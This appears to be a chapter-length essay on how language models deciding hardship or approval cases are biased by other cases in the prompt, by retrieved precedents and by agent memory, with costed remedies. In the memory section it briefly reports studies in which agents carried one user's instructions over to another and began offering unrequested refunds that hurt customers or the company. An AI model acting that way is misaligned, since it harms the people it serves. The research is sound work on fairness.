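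There are other reasons for caution. Temkit worked alone and wrote all 63 items. Five outside raters often disagreed about which code items were clear and which were ambiguous. The software could not read a "yes" or "no" in 7% of responses overall and 22% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations, but it would have been 0.025 if every unreadable answer had gone against the effect and 0.32 if every one had gone in its favour, though neither extreme is likely. The results also changed with the method of analysis. An earlier version put the effect of negative histories at 2.6 times that of positive ones, rather than 1.5 times.

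### Strong and weak cases first

Older experiments show contrast more directly. Search engine researchers ask people to rate how well documents answer a query, and some had found that raters are more generous after seeing poor documents. This is called threshold priming, because the early documents seem to set the standard for the later ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models do the same.

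They took documents that human assessors had rated 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 and placed either excellent documents (all 3s) or irrelevant ones (all 0s) before them. The model then rated the whole list. The later documents were the same in both versions, so any difference in their average rating came from the earlier documents or from noise. They ran 20 trials on each of ten search topics.

When four documents came first and the ratings of the next four were compared, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models all tended to give lower ratings after the excellent documents. GPT-4 did so on nine of the ten topics. The largest Llama 2 model was less consistent. When four documents came first and eight followed, it showed no significant difference, and with eight of each it gave slightly higher ratings after the excellent documents. The direction of the influence can therefore depend on the length of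 the list. The documents shared one prompt, so this was a batch rather than a conversation, but the same contrast could occur wherever strong cases come first.

A follow-up by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) covered 49 topics and tried to reduce the effect by giving three older models a personality. Telling the models to act like an emotionally stable person narrowed the gap between the two versions in six of eight set-ups for every model. Telling them to act like a person open to new experience narrowed it in all eight for Llama 3 70B but in only two for GPT-3.5. These results are a weak basis for a remedy because, with ten personalities to choose from, some would beat the default by luck. The researchers also did not check whether the ratings remained accurate, and a model that gave every document the same mark would show no priming.

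Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, used a task closer to the hardship office's. A model acted as a university admissions officer and decided on students one after another, with its earlier decisions still in the conversation. The researchers put the same students in different orders and checked whether the decisions changed. All these models are now well behind the best available, so the experiments' designs are more useful than their numbers. An office could run the same test on its own files by shuffling them and having the model decide the cases again.

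### An earlier verdict on the same case

The woman in case 412 might send in a bank statement and ask the office to look again. If the official pastes her request and the statement into the same conversation, the context contains other people's cases and the model's own refusal of hers.

In a similar experiment, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. The text was the same. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this version. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points.

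Because every earlier score was low, this doesn't establish that the number itself pulled the new score down. The models might be harsher on anything described as a failed first attempt, and in a closer look at a few cases, it made little difference how low the earlier score was. A second experiment, which used a company's classification data, is better evidence of assimilation. The researchers put a wrong label in the prompt as the previous verdict, and 10% of the judgments that had been correct changed to that label. A warning to disregard the earlier verdict did not reduce the overall effect on scores, but it did improve accuracy in the classification task.

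This kind of influence may be worse for an applicant than the influence of a stranger's case. Applicants ask for a second look to have the first decision reconsidered, and a model that leans towards its earlier refusal makes a mistake harder to correct.

### Human officials and the previous case

People who decide cases in sequence have a similar problem. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied interviewers for a German study grant and for a consulting company. All five groups were less likely to say "yes" if they had just said it.

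| Decision-makers | Evidence | Chance of a "yes" after a "yes", compared with after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| US asylum judges | 150,357 cases | up to 3.3 percentage points lower |
| Baseball umpires calling strikes | 1.5 million pitches | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Loan officers paid for every approval | field experiment with 188 officers in three pay groups | 8 percentage points lower |
| Study grant interviewers | about 29,000 interviews | about 15% lower |
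| Company interviewers | about 8,000 interviews | about 40% lower |

The last two figures are relative, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage points above them. The asylum and baseball figures come from Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46*. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue estimate that the order of cases alone reversed about 2% of asylum decisions, although they can't tell from their data which of those decisions were right. The effect was stronger when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and among less experienced judges.

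The loan officers, who had ten years' experience on average, reviewed files in an experiment. According to Chicago Booth Review's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*, one group received a small payment for each approval regardless of the loan's quality. The other groups earned money for approving good loans, and one of them also lost money for approving bad ones. The bias was weaker in the groups paid for accuracy, so some of it seems to come from a lack of effort, which an employer can address.

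In the interview study, the two organisations assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots more or less at random and set no quotas, so one candidate's success gave an interviewer no reason to mark down the next. Two other people also assessed each candidate, which gave the researchers a separate measure of quality. The previous candidate influenced an interviewer's assessment about three times as much as the average other candidate in the sequence did. If the previous candidate won one extra "yes" vote, the next one's chance of final admission or hiring fell by about 20%. The study grant programme told its interviewers about the problem, but this did not help.

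There are two main explanations for why one case affects the decision on the next. Under the gambler's fallacy, people expect good and bad cases to alternate, so a judge who has just granted asylum expects the next claim to be weaker. Under contrast, a case looks weaker after a strong one and stronger after a weak one. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue favour the gambler's fallacy but can't fully rule out contrast. Radbruch and Schiprowski favour contrast, partly because a previous candidate's strength in one quality had most effect on the next candidate's mark for the same quality. Under either explanation, a person can be marked down for following a strong candidate.

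### How the human and AI effects compare

Human officials already had this problem, so an office that replaces them with a chat assistant doesn't introduce it. It is harder to say whether the assistant makes it worse, because none of these researchers gave people and models the same files. The 2% of asylum decisions and Temkit's 15.3% aren't directly comparable, because the asylum figure comes from ordinary sequences of cases, while Temkit used artificially one-sided or balanced histories and deliberately made about a third of the items ambiguous.

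The direction of the human bias is more predictable, since a "yes" made the next "yes" less likely in all five groups. Models have shown contrast, assimilation and sometimes neither, depending on the model, the task and the length of the list. A manager who knows about the human bias can look for it in the records, but an office that uses a model would have to find out which bias, if any, its own system has.

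The effect also seems to last longer when a model decides than when a person does. An interviewer is influenced mainly by the last candidate, and longer breaks are associated with a weaker effect. A conversation with a model has no equivalent of a break, because Monday's cases are still in the context when the official returns on Friday. In Temkit's small test, five early refusals had as much effect as five recent ones. An unlucky run of cases might therefore affect one or two applicants when a human official decides, but every later applicant when a model decides in one long conversation. This is the best reason to think that AI could make the problem bigger, though the evidence comes from only two models and one kind of task.

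But an official can't forget the file she has just read, whereas the office can completely remove earlier cases from the model's context by starting a new conversation for each one. In this respect, a model could treat applicants more separately than any human official does. Even if the woman in case 412 accepts that a human official might also have compared her with the previous applicant, she could reasonably ask why the office left 411 other people's cases in the conversation when it didn't have to.

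## Past cases retrieved as precedents or kept in memory

An office that gives each application its own prompt may still add similar past cases to the prompt to keep decisions consistent. The software searches the office's records and adds the few closest cases, each with its facts and recorded decision.

Some systems search past cases by scoring them on the words they share with the new one. Others turn each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pick the past cases with the closest numbers. Both methods measure overall similarity, which is a problem for the woman in case 412. Most of her application describes her rent, her income and her £1,400 in savings, and only the last paragraph mentions the funeral. The closest matches may well come from people with similar finances but no funeral to pay for, whom the office rightly refused.

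Other people's cases can also reach the prompt through the memory of an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as databases. Many agents save notes or whole records of past tasks and look them up later, so an office's agent may apply what it saved from one applicant's case to another's. Officials may not know which past cases the agent is using, whereas an office that retrieves precedents has at least decided that past cases should count.

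### What good precedents do

Past decisions can show what a vague rule means in practice. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared past decisions with written rules on two tasks: deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and rating how toxic a post was from the perspective of each of two groups with different experience of online abuse.

Their software found 15 similar past cases for each new one. The decision-maker, a person or a language model, marked each past case as a precedent, or as not applicable because some critical fact differed. A language model compared the new case with each past case in a separate prompt. The new decision then followed from the decisions in the precedents.

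In four of the five groups, people who worked this way were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than people who worked from written rules, and models were 21 to 33 points more accurate. The fifth group, a Reddit community that tolerates most comments, showed no significant difference. In the first four groups, people who reviewed the same past cases but could then decide as they liked were no more accurate than people who worked from written rules, though in the fifth they were.

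"Accurate" here meant matching decisions already on record for that group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that past decisions convey a group's practice, but it doesn't test whether the practice is fair. Chen and Zhang also treated every past decision as correct, which a hardship office can't safely do.

### Recorded decisions and facts

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested what happens when a model sees past cases next to a written policy. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. One team member wrote 310 requests, and the team kept the 65 borderline ones, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four attempts.

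For each request, the same person wrote six near-copies by changing one to five details. Under the policy, three should be approved and three refused. DeepSeek then decided the original request with one set of three in the prompt, marked as all approved, all denied or without decisions. The request and the policy never changed, and the prompt always included an instruction to apply the policy to the request's own facts. Each figure in the table comes from 390 decisions, six for each request.

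| Recorded decisions on the three past cases | Approval rate when their facts supported approval | Approval rate when their facts supported refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised the approval rate by 38.5 points with one set of facts and 44.9 with the other, an average of about 42. The facts had the opposite effect when no decisions were shown, as DeepSeek's approval rate was about 26 points lower next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved refusal.

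DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests when it was given no past cases, 44.1% when it was given three near-copies that had been correctly approved, and 28.7% when it was given three that had been correctly denied. On average, borderline applicants therefore did worse with accurate precedents than with none, even when every precedent was an approval.

GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 points for recorded decisions and 21 for facts. On policies invented for the study, recorded decisions moved approval by 54 points in DeepSeek and by 31 in both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In a separate comparison, the effect in DeepSeek fell from 55 to 38 points when the model reasoned before answering. Recorded decisions moved Luna's approval by 27 points even on the 45 of 65 requests that it had decided the same way in all six attempts without past cases.

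### A refund request to Steam

In one of the 65 requests, a customer asks the online games shop Steam to refund a survival game she bought nine days ago and has played for three hours. An update has since removed the online co-op mode that the shop page advertised. The paraphrased policy guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for under two hours, and allows discretionary review of other requests.

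In the three past cases that deserved refusal, the customers had made the same complaint about the co-op mode as she did, but each case had a further problem. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had been banned for cheating, which ends the right to a refund for that game. The third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours.

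DeepSeek approved the request in one of six attempts when given no past cases, in none of six when the three past cases were shown as denied, and in all six when they were shown as approved. One of its answers described the removal of the advertised mode as a valid ground for a discretionary refund, "as in similar past cases".

If the refund desk really had refunded a customer with 120 hours of play because the co-op mode was gone, a new employee might reasonably infer that the desk takes that complaint very seriously. But two of the three approvals contradicted the written policy, which should have made a careful reader suspect the records.

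This example doesn't show the effect of the facts. In the set of cases that deserved approval, the customers had played for 40 to 90 minutes. When the cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek refused the request every time with either set, so the approval rate was already zero and couldn't fall.

### Are the facts correcting the model?

In other requests, such facts might lower approval for a good reason. A customer who played for three hours stands out as over the limit when compared with three who played for under two, and the model may be right to take that into account. If that were the whole explanation, the effect should appear mainly in requests that deserve refusal.

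Yao and colleagues therefore had three people judge 40 of the requests using only the policy and the facts, and then agree on an answer. They approved 19, denied 20 and found too little information in one. Past cases with approvable facts lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.6 points on the requests that the people approved and by 23.3 points on those they denied. The past cases moved the model toward the human answer on the denied requests but away from it on the approved ones, so the effect is not just a correction. With so few requests, however, the comparison is imprecise, and the true difference between the two effects could be as large as about 25 points in either direction.

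The cause may be a contrast effect like the one in long conversations. Or the model may treat any difference between the request and the approvable cases as a defect, even when the policy doesn't make that difference decisive. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether people would resist the same influence, because the human judges decided each request without seeing past cases next to it.

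### Less similar past cases

An office's records won't always contain near-copies of a new request. In a further experiment, DeepSeek decided each request next to past cases written for a different request under the same policy. Switching the recorded decisions in these cases moved approval by 9 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Switching them in near-copies moved approval by 43 points. The facts still had an effect of 22 points, compared with 29 when the past cases were near-copies.

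A past decision influences the model more when its case is closer to the new one, and in one respect precedents ought to work this way. But search software looks for the closest cases, so it tends to find the decisions that influence the model most, including any that are wrong. An office with thousands of short, similar applications probably has near-copies of most of them on file. If it doesn't, the past decisions give the model little guidance, but the facts of those cases may still distort its judgment.

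### Re-deciding the stored cases first

Yao and colleagues also tried checking recorded decisions before using them. They built a store of 468 past cases under invented policies and reversed up to half of the recorded decisions. Before giving DeepSeek a retrieved case, they had a separate call to DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 decide it again from its facts, and they replaced the recorded decision with the new one.

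The goal, set in advance, was that re-deciding would cut by at least 70% the shift in new decisions caused by reversing a quarter of the records at random. The four versions tested cut it by an estimated 31–50%, and the data could not rule out no reduction. The checking model also makes mistakes, which can change a new decision even when the original record was right.

An additional analysis, which counted only shifts in the direction of the reversed records, was more favourable. The table includes two simpler remedies.

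| What DeepSeek saw | Shift with random errors in a quarter of records | Shift when the errors were in the cases that the search ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions as recorded | 18 points | 40 points |
| Decisions as recorded, with an instruction to work each one out again | 11 points | 39 points |
| Facts only | 3 points | 17 points |
| Re-decided cases | −2 to 6 points | 5 to 10 points |

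Precedents can improve accuracy even when some of the records are wrong. On 44 requests with a definite answer under the rules, DeepSeek was right 89% of the time without past cases and 95% with them, even when a quarter of the records were wrong.

Having the model re-decide past cases works better for requests like these than for discretionary ones. If officials once paid an applicant because of a funeral, the record is valuable because people with authority made that judgment. If the model's decision replaced theirs, new decisions would be consistent with the model's but might not be consistent with the office's.

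### Notes from one person's case

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several users and can use what they save from one user when serving another. They define unintentional cross-user contamination as a harmful transfer in which nobody does anything wrong. One user gives the agent information valid only in that user's context, and that information influences the agent's decision for someone else, who gets a worse result.

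For example, a user of a hospital database asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. A later user who means the calendar year asks the same question and gets 2 when the right answer is 0. An agent can also carry over a way of presenting results, such as rounding, or a procedure, such as counting each patient only once.

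The researchers wrote 34 harmless instructions of this kind and paired each with up to three later tasks. The agent completed all of these tasks correctly when the instruction was not in its memory. One agent worked with two hospital databases and saved that work, and another helped users of a Slack workspace with a shared conversation history. Both ran on GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. Contamination occurred in 60% and 71% of runs on the two databases and in 57% on Slack.

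The experiment shows that the agent often failed to recognise when another person's instruction in its context didn't apply. Its error rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the instructions to cause errors if the agent reused them, and chose similar tasks to follow. The hospital agent's memory also held only five entries, and it retrieved four of them each time. Many of the errors were hard to notice. On one database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing ones.

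Removing such instructions before saving reduced contamination from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the databases. The hospital agent also saved the program code it had written, and the instruction remained in that code after its wording was removed.

In the hardship office, an official might tell the agent to count all the money in one applicant's joint account because her former partner has given up his share. If the agent saves this as a rule for all joint accounts, it could refuse a later applicant who owns only half the money in his account.

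Sharing can also be useful. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents share general procedures but kept each user's preferences separate. In four models, the share of correct steps on websites was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than for agents that learned only from their own user. In tests on one of these models, the gain disappeared when the user's own history already covered the same websites.

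In another version, agents could see other users' preferences, which were labeled with their source, and were told not to let them override the current user's. The agents still misapplied those preferences in at least 3% of the failures the researchers examined, and in 11% for one model on coding tasks. It would therefore be fairly safe for a hardship office to share a method for reading bank statements, but a label and a warning would not fully protect applicants from having notes about somebody else's savings misapplied to them.

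### How one wrong decision spreads

Suppose the model misses the last paragraph of the woman's letter and refuses application 412. The office stores the case as "savings £1,400, refused". Months later, a man applies with £1,300 in savings, which will pay for his wife's funeral. The search finds application 412, and the recorded refusal makes another refusal more likely. If the model refuses him, the office stores that case too. When the next bereaved person applies, the search finds two refusals, which look like settled practice.

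A rough calculation suggests how far this could go. Suppose the model sees k past cases with each new one, and that reversing all k recorded decisions changes the chance of approval by b. If each past case contributes equally, one wrong record changes a later applicant's chance by b/k. Every new case retrieves k old ones, so in the long run each case is retrieved k times on average. One wrong decision therefore changes about k × b/k = b later decisions directly. Those can change others in turn, for a total of

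b + b² + b³ + … = b/(1 − b)

With the 42-point effect of near-copies, b is 0.42 and each wrong decision changes about 0.7 later ones on average. With the 9-point effect of less similar cases, it changes about 0.1. The higher figure assumes that every case is borderline and has near-copies on file, so a real average should be lower. But some wrong decisions would change far more results than the average. For example, at 14 points each (0.42/3), one used as a near-copy precedent for 30 later applicants would directly change about four of their results.

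Experiments with agents show similar feedback. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents copy a stored case more closely when it resembles the new task. A hospital database agent with a fixed memory answered 17% of questions correctly. Its score fell to 13% when it saved all its work, including errors, and rose to 39% when it saved only correct work. A driving agent showed the same pattern. The researchers identified correct work by checking it against known answers, which an office deciding hardship claims doesn't have. When a language model chose what to save, the hospital agent reached 31%, but the driving agent did worse than with its fixed memory.

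Agents often condense past cases into general rules, and a faulty rule affects the cases that follow. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out that an agent could derive the same rule again from those later cases after somebody deletes it. Their evidence for this is only a statistical association between older and newer rules. They have better evidence that keeping such rules is harmful. In four comparisons on simulated household and shopping tasks, agents that discarded their rules after each task had success rates 3 to 28 percentage points higher than agents that kept them. If the woman in case 412 wins an appeal, the office should also look for later refusals that relied on hers.

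A harmful pattern can also begin with decisions that were right. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the example of a customer service agent that starts offering refunds nobody requested after its past refunds earned good ratings. They wrote 40 test cases with such histories in memory. In more than 60% of them, leading models of the time repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the customer or the company. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, write that this can happen when a record keeps the successful outcome but omits the circumstances that justified it.

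### When is a past case a precedent?

Precedents are supposed to influence later decisions, so influence from a past case is not wrong in itself. A precedent is evidence of what the office's standard means, and that standard is the same for everyone. If the office has decided that money set aside for a funeral does not count as savings, the woman in case 412 can rely on that decision, and so can anyone else in her position. Contamination is wrong because it changes her result through something that has no bearing on how the standard applies to her.

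On this view, much of the effect of recorded decisions could be legitimate. A model that follows the office's considered decisions in very similar cases helps to treat like cases alike. But this holds only if the office stands by those decisions. DeepSeek followed false records as well as true ones, and had only the written policy to tell them apart. There is little reason to treat a verdict that the system produced last week and saved without review as a precedent, even if it is stored in the same database as decisions that officials considered carefully.

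The effect of the facts is harder to defend. A past case without a decision carries no authority. It is also perverse for approvable past cases to make a similar request less likely to succeed, especially when people would approve that request.

A precedent also needs to state the reason for the decision. The records in Yao and colleagues' experiment contained only facts and a one-word decision, so the model had to infer which facts had mattered. A record that said "Refused because of savings, with no urgent need for the money" would let a later reader see that the case differs from one involving a funeral. Chen and Zhang's method has the model check directly for such differences, but with 15 past cases this takes 15 extra requests to the model for each applicant.

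Yang and colleagues count a transfer as contamination only if it harms the later user. That is a sensible way to measure a system's errors, but it is too narrow for individual consideration. An applicant who receives a payment because the agent misapplied somebody else's note benefits from the error, but her own case did not decide the outcome.

Even a carefully kept set of precedents may not cover a new case. If no previous applicant to the hardship office had funeral money in the bank, every past case on savings should be marked as not applicable, and the decision has to be based on the policy and the woman's own letter. A system that follows the closest matches instead will refuse her because the office has never handled a case like hers.

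## Ways to keep cases apart and what they cost

The simplest way to stop other people's cases from affecting application 412 is to leave them out of its prompt. The main objection has been the cost of repeating the instructions 1,000 times, but prompt caching now removes most of that cost.

### One case per prompt

A model processes a prompt from beginning to end, so its internal representation of the instructions doesn't depend on which application follows them. The provider can store that representation after the first request and reuse it for the next 999. For Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the stored text must come at the start of the prompt, match exactly in every request and, on the current models, be at least 512 tokens long. By default it expires after five minutes without use. OpenAI offers a similar service, also with a minimum length.

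The office has to put all the shared text, including the request for a verdict, before the application. It also has to mark the end of the instructions as the point where storage stops. Anthropic's automatic setting stores the whole prompt, and because each prompt contains a new application, the office would pay to store 1,000 texts that no later request matches. If the office sends requests in parallel, it should send one first and wait for the response to start before sending the rest, because the stored instructions aren't available until then.

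Separate prompts close both the text channel and the verdict channel, but a model's decisions can still depend on how the instruction is worded. When Xie and Alanwar reworded the instruction for single items, the five smaller models changed 3.1–8.3% of their decisions on harm and grading. Some applicants near the threshold would therefore get a different result if the office had worded its instruction differently, though the wording is the same for everyone. Past cases can also still enter the prompt through a search or an agent's memory, unless the office turns those off.

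### What 1,000 decisions cost

Suppose, as before, that the instructions take 4,000 tokens, each application takes 1,000 and each answer takes 100. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing text for five minutes cost $5 per million tokens and reading it back cost $0.20.

The batch service described in Anthropic's *Batch processing* halves all these prices for requests that can wait, usually for less than an hour, and still keeps each request separate. The two discounts combine, but the requests run at the same time and in any order, so typically 30% to 98% of them reuse the stored instructions. The ranges in the table show the costs at those two rates, assuming that storing the instructions again is charged for every request that can't reuse them.

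| How the office sends 1,000 applications | Standard prices | Batch service |
|---|---|---|
| One per prompt, no caching | $22.00 | $11.00 |
| One per prompt, instructions cached | $6.82 | $3.59–$10.12 |
| 25 per prompt, no caching | $6.64 | $3.32 |
| 25 per prompt, instructions cached | $6.05 | $3.02–$3.28 |

At standard prices, keeping the applicants apart costs 18 cents more per 1,000 decisions than batching without a cache, and 77 cents more than batching with one. Longer applications don't change these differences, because the model reads every application once under either method.

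Xie and Alanwar give the general rule. Let S be the length of the instructions, L the length of an application, k the number of cases in a batch, and c the price of reading stored text as a share of the normal price. Ignoring output and the first storage charge, the cost per case in full-price tokens is

one case per prompt, cached: cS + L

k cases per prompt, not cached: S/k + L

Separate prompts are cheaper than batching when c is below 1/k, where k is the number of cases in a batch. With batches of 25, 1/k is 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a c of 5%, so batching is cheaper by 40 tokens per case (1,160 against 1,200). Claude Fable 5.2 has a c of 2.5%, so separate prompts are cheaper, at $12.84 per 1,000 decisions against $13.28 for batching. An office that runs its own model can reuse stored text of any length at almost no cost.

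Cost is therefore a weak reason for the hardship office to put several applicants in one prompt, even if it uses the batch service and gets few cache hits. In the table's worst case, separate prompts through that service add about $7 per 1,000 applicants, or less than one cent each.

### Attention masks

A second method keeps the cases in one prompt but uses an attention mask to stop the model from connecting them. Attention lets a model draw on earlier words when it processes a new one, and a mask blocks chosen connections. The mask can let the model draw on the instructions while it processes application 412, but not on the other 24 applications.

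The verdicts need the same protection. Xie and Alanwar point out that several earlier designs kept the items apart while the model read them but let it draw on all of them when it wrote. Under such a design, the model in the hardship office would read the woman's letter in isolation but decide her case with access to everyone's finances. Each verdict has to depend only on the instructions and its own application. The case's label and the numbers marking each word's position must not reveal the case's place in the batch either.

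A mask that meets these conditions removes the same influences as separate prompts. Xie and Alanwar recommend it based on its design but did not test one. Using a mask also requires control of the software that runs the model, which a customer of an ordinary commercial service doesn't normally have. The customer sends text and can't normally change the attention pattern. Caching is so cheap that few offices would have a reason to build a mask.

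### Voting over new orders

An office that has already chosen to use batches could run each one several times in different orders and take the majority verdict for each applicant. Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues developed this method in *BatchPrompt* (2024), using two older OpenAI models. In one example, a model had to determine from a short passage whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament. Across five orderings of a batch of 16, it answered yes three times and no twice, so the correct answer, yes, won by one vote.

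Voting recovered much of the accuracy lost in large batches. With 64 questions per prompt, GPT-4 answered 72.8% of one set correctly after one round and 86.3% after nine, compared with 90.6% when asked one question at a time. To save money, the researchers also had the model mark each answer as confident or not, and stopped voting on a question after two identical, confident answers in a row. This settled about 80% of the questions within two rounds. With batches of 32, the full method matched the accuracy of asking questions one at a time on three tasks while using 19–31% of the input tokens.

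Lin and colleagues measured accuracy, and their token savings date from before caching was cheap. Xie and Alanwar measured how voting affects flips. They randomly divided the same items into batches twice, ran each batch in nine orders, and compared the majority verdicts from the two divisions. Voting over three orders left 71–76% of the flips, five left 60–69% and nine left 52–60%. Of the 84 people whose result changed when the hardship office reshuffled the applications, 44 to 50 would still get a different answer after a vote over nine orders. Stopping the vote early could leave more flips, because verdicts also flip on many items where the model appears confident.

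Reordering fails for two reasons, which show up if the score in one run is split into three parts:

score = the case's own average + effect of its neighbours + effect of the arrangement

Changing the order of the cases changes how their arrangement affects the score, and these effects tend to cancel out over many runs. The effect of the neighbours remains because they are the same 24 people in every run. Suppose the woman's own average is +0.1, just above the threshold of zero, and her neighbours' poverty lowers her score by 0.3. However many orders the office tries, her scores will centre on −0.2 and the majority decision will tend to be refusal.

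Averaging the scores over r orders leaves a variance of V + A/r, where V is the variance from the neighbours and A is the variance from the arrangement. In the voting experiment, the neighbours contributed about 17% of the variance due to surroundings, so averaging over nine orders leaves 0.17 + 0.83/9 = 0.26 of that variance. Flips fall only with the square root of the variance, so about half of the flips remain (√0.26 = 0.51). With unlimited orders, about 41% would remain (√0.17 = 0.41).

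The second reason is that averaging reduces flips only by the square root of the number of orders, and at nine orders this matters more than the neighbours do. Even if the neighbours had no effect, averaging nine scores would leave about a third of the flips. A majority vote would remove fewer, because it counts a narrow refusal the same as a clear one. Xie and Alanwar estimate that it would leave 42–45%.

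At the prices above, with the instructions cached, running the applications in nine different orders costs about $54 per 1,000 applications. That is eight times what the office would pay for separate prompts, and the applicants would still affect one another's results.

### Voting over new batches

Drawing new neighbours for each round deals with the first problem. If the office decides every application in fifteen independently drawn batches and takes the majority result, no single group of neighbours determines the outcome. A borderline applicant who is approved in 70% of random batches would be approved in about 95% of such votes. Among the hardship office's 200 borderline applicants, the expected number whose result changes between two complete runs would fall from 84 to about 19.

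The office would pay about $90 for this. Voting gives a stable answer, but that answer is the model's usual one in a batch, which often differs from its answer to the same case alone. Averaged over the smaller models on the harm and grading tasks, voting over fifteen batches only reduced that disagreement from 16.0% of items to 12.6%, with a range of 8.4–17.8% across models and tasks. Going from nine batches to fifteen changed the figure by at most 0.7 percentage points, so more votes would hardly help.

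Part of this gap arises because some models are stricter or more lenient overall in batches. Xie and Alanwar therefore adjusted the threshold in each batch run to match the share of positive decisions for single items. The majority still disagreed on 7.9–13.5% of items. An office that corrected its overall approval rate would get the right total but still give many of the payments to different people.

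The answer a model gives when it judges a case alone is not necessarily the correct one. After the same adjustment, single-item decisions differed from the majority decision of thirteen batches about as often as one more batch did (10.4% and 11.0%). In that sense, a prompt with no other cases is just another context. The argument for judging cases separately is about fairness more than accuracy, because other applicants' files can't affect a result if the model doesn't see them. If comparison does help a model apply a vague standard, the office can put the same worked examples in the instructions for every case. Reading 5,000 cached tokens of examples for each of 1,000 applications would add about $1 in total. The examples may distort some verdicts, as retrieved precedents do, but officials can choose them carefully and they don't vary by chance.

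### Mixing cases and batching only the clear ones

Two cheaper remedies change which cases go together. The first is to mix likely approvals with likely refusals, which Temkit suggests for anyone who can't give each item a fresh context. This avoids long runs of one answer, but the model still sees each case among others and in some order, and even balanced histories shifted the models' answers.

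Mixing also requires a forecast of each case's result. If the forecast is based on savings alone, application 412 is labeled a likely refusal before the model has read about the funeral. An office that labels applicants should at least keep the labels out of the prompt.

Selective batching puts only clear cases together and gives the rest their own prompts. It works best when the whole task is clear, as with star ratings. Picking out the clear cases within a difficult task is much less reliable. In the harm and grading tasks, items that the smaller models were unsure about when judging them alone flipped 14–38% of the time, but many of the sure ones flipped too. The share of unsure items ranged from 2.4% to 47.8% depending on the model and task, so for some models this filter would separate out almost no cases. To learn how sure a model is about a case on its own, the office also has to run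 that case alone, which already produces the individual verdict.

A case is especially likely to look clear when the fact that should decide it is hidden. An applicant with £1,400 in savings against a limit of £1,000 looks like an easy refusal from the figures alone. An office could guard against this by accepting grants from a batch but deciding each refusal again in its own prompt. That would protect applicants from refusals caused by other cases in the batch, though it would leave mistaken grants in place. At current prices, it would also cost more than deciding every case separately from the start.

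### Separate prompts on shared hardware

Even when each applicant has her own prompt, her result can change slightly with the number of requests being processed at the same time, because providers run many customers' requests together on the same chips.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's calculations contain very long sums, which the software may divide differently when the server is busy, and this changes the last digits. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, that change can affect which one the model writes.

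This differs from sharing a prompt, because the model never reads the other requests. The woman's verdict could depend on how many other requests there are and how the software groups them, so it could change on a busy afternoon, but not because the other applicants are poor. *CoRun* (2026) notes that in most of the optimised routines its system uses, moving a request within a group of the same shape doesn't change its result.

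The effect can be large in long texts but seems small in short verdicts. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely next token. It wrote 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". A changed word alters the context for everything after it, so small differences grow as the text continues.

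Rounding differences have little room to grow when the verdict is a single word or digit. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, rounding alone changed only 0.5–2.1% of decisions on harm and grading, far fewer than new random batches did. Each prompt held 25 items, so early changes could affect later verdicts. Rounding may change fewer decisions when each prompt holds a single case, but Xie and Alanwar did not measure this. It may have more effect on a model that reasons at length before it decides. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), earlier work found that computing batch size and chip type changed the answers and accuracy of reasoning models.

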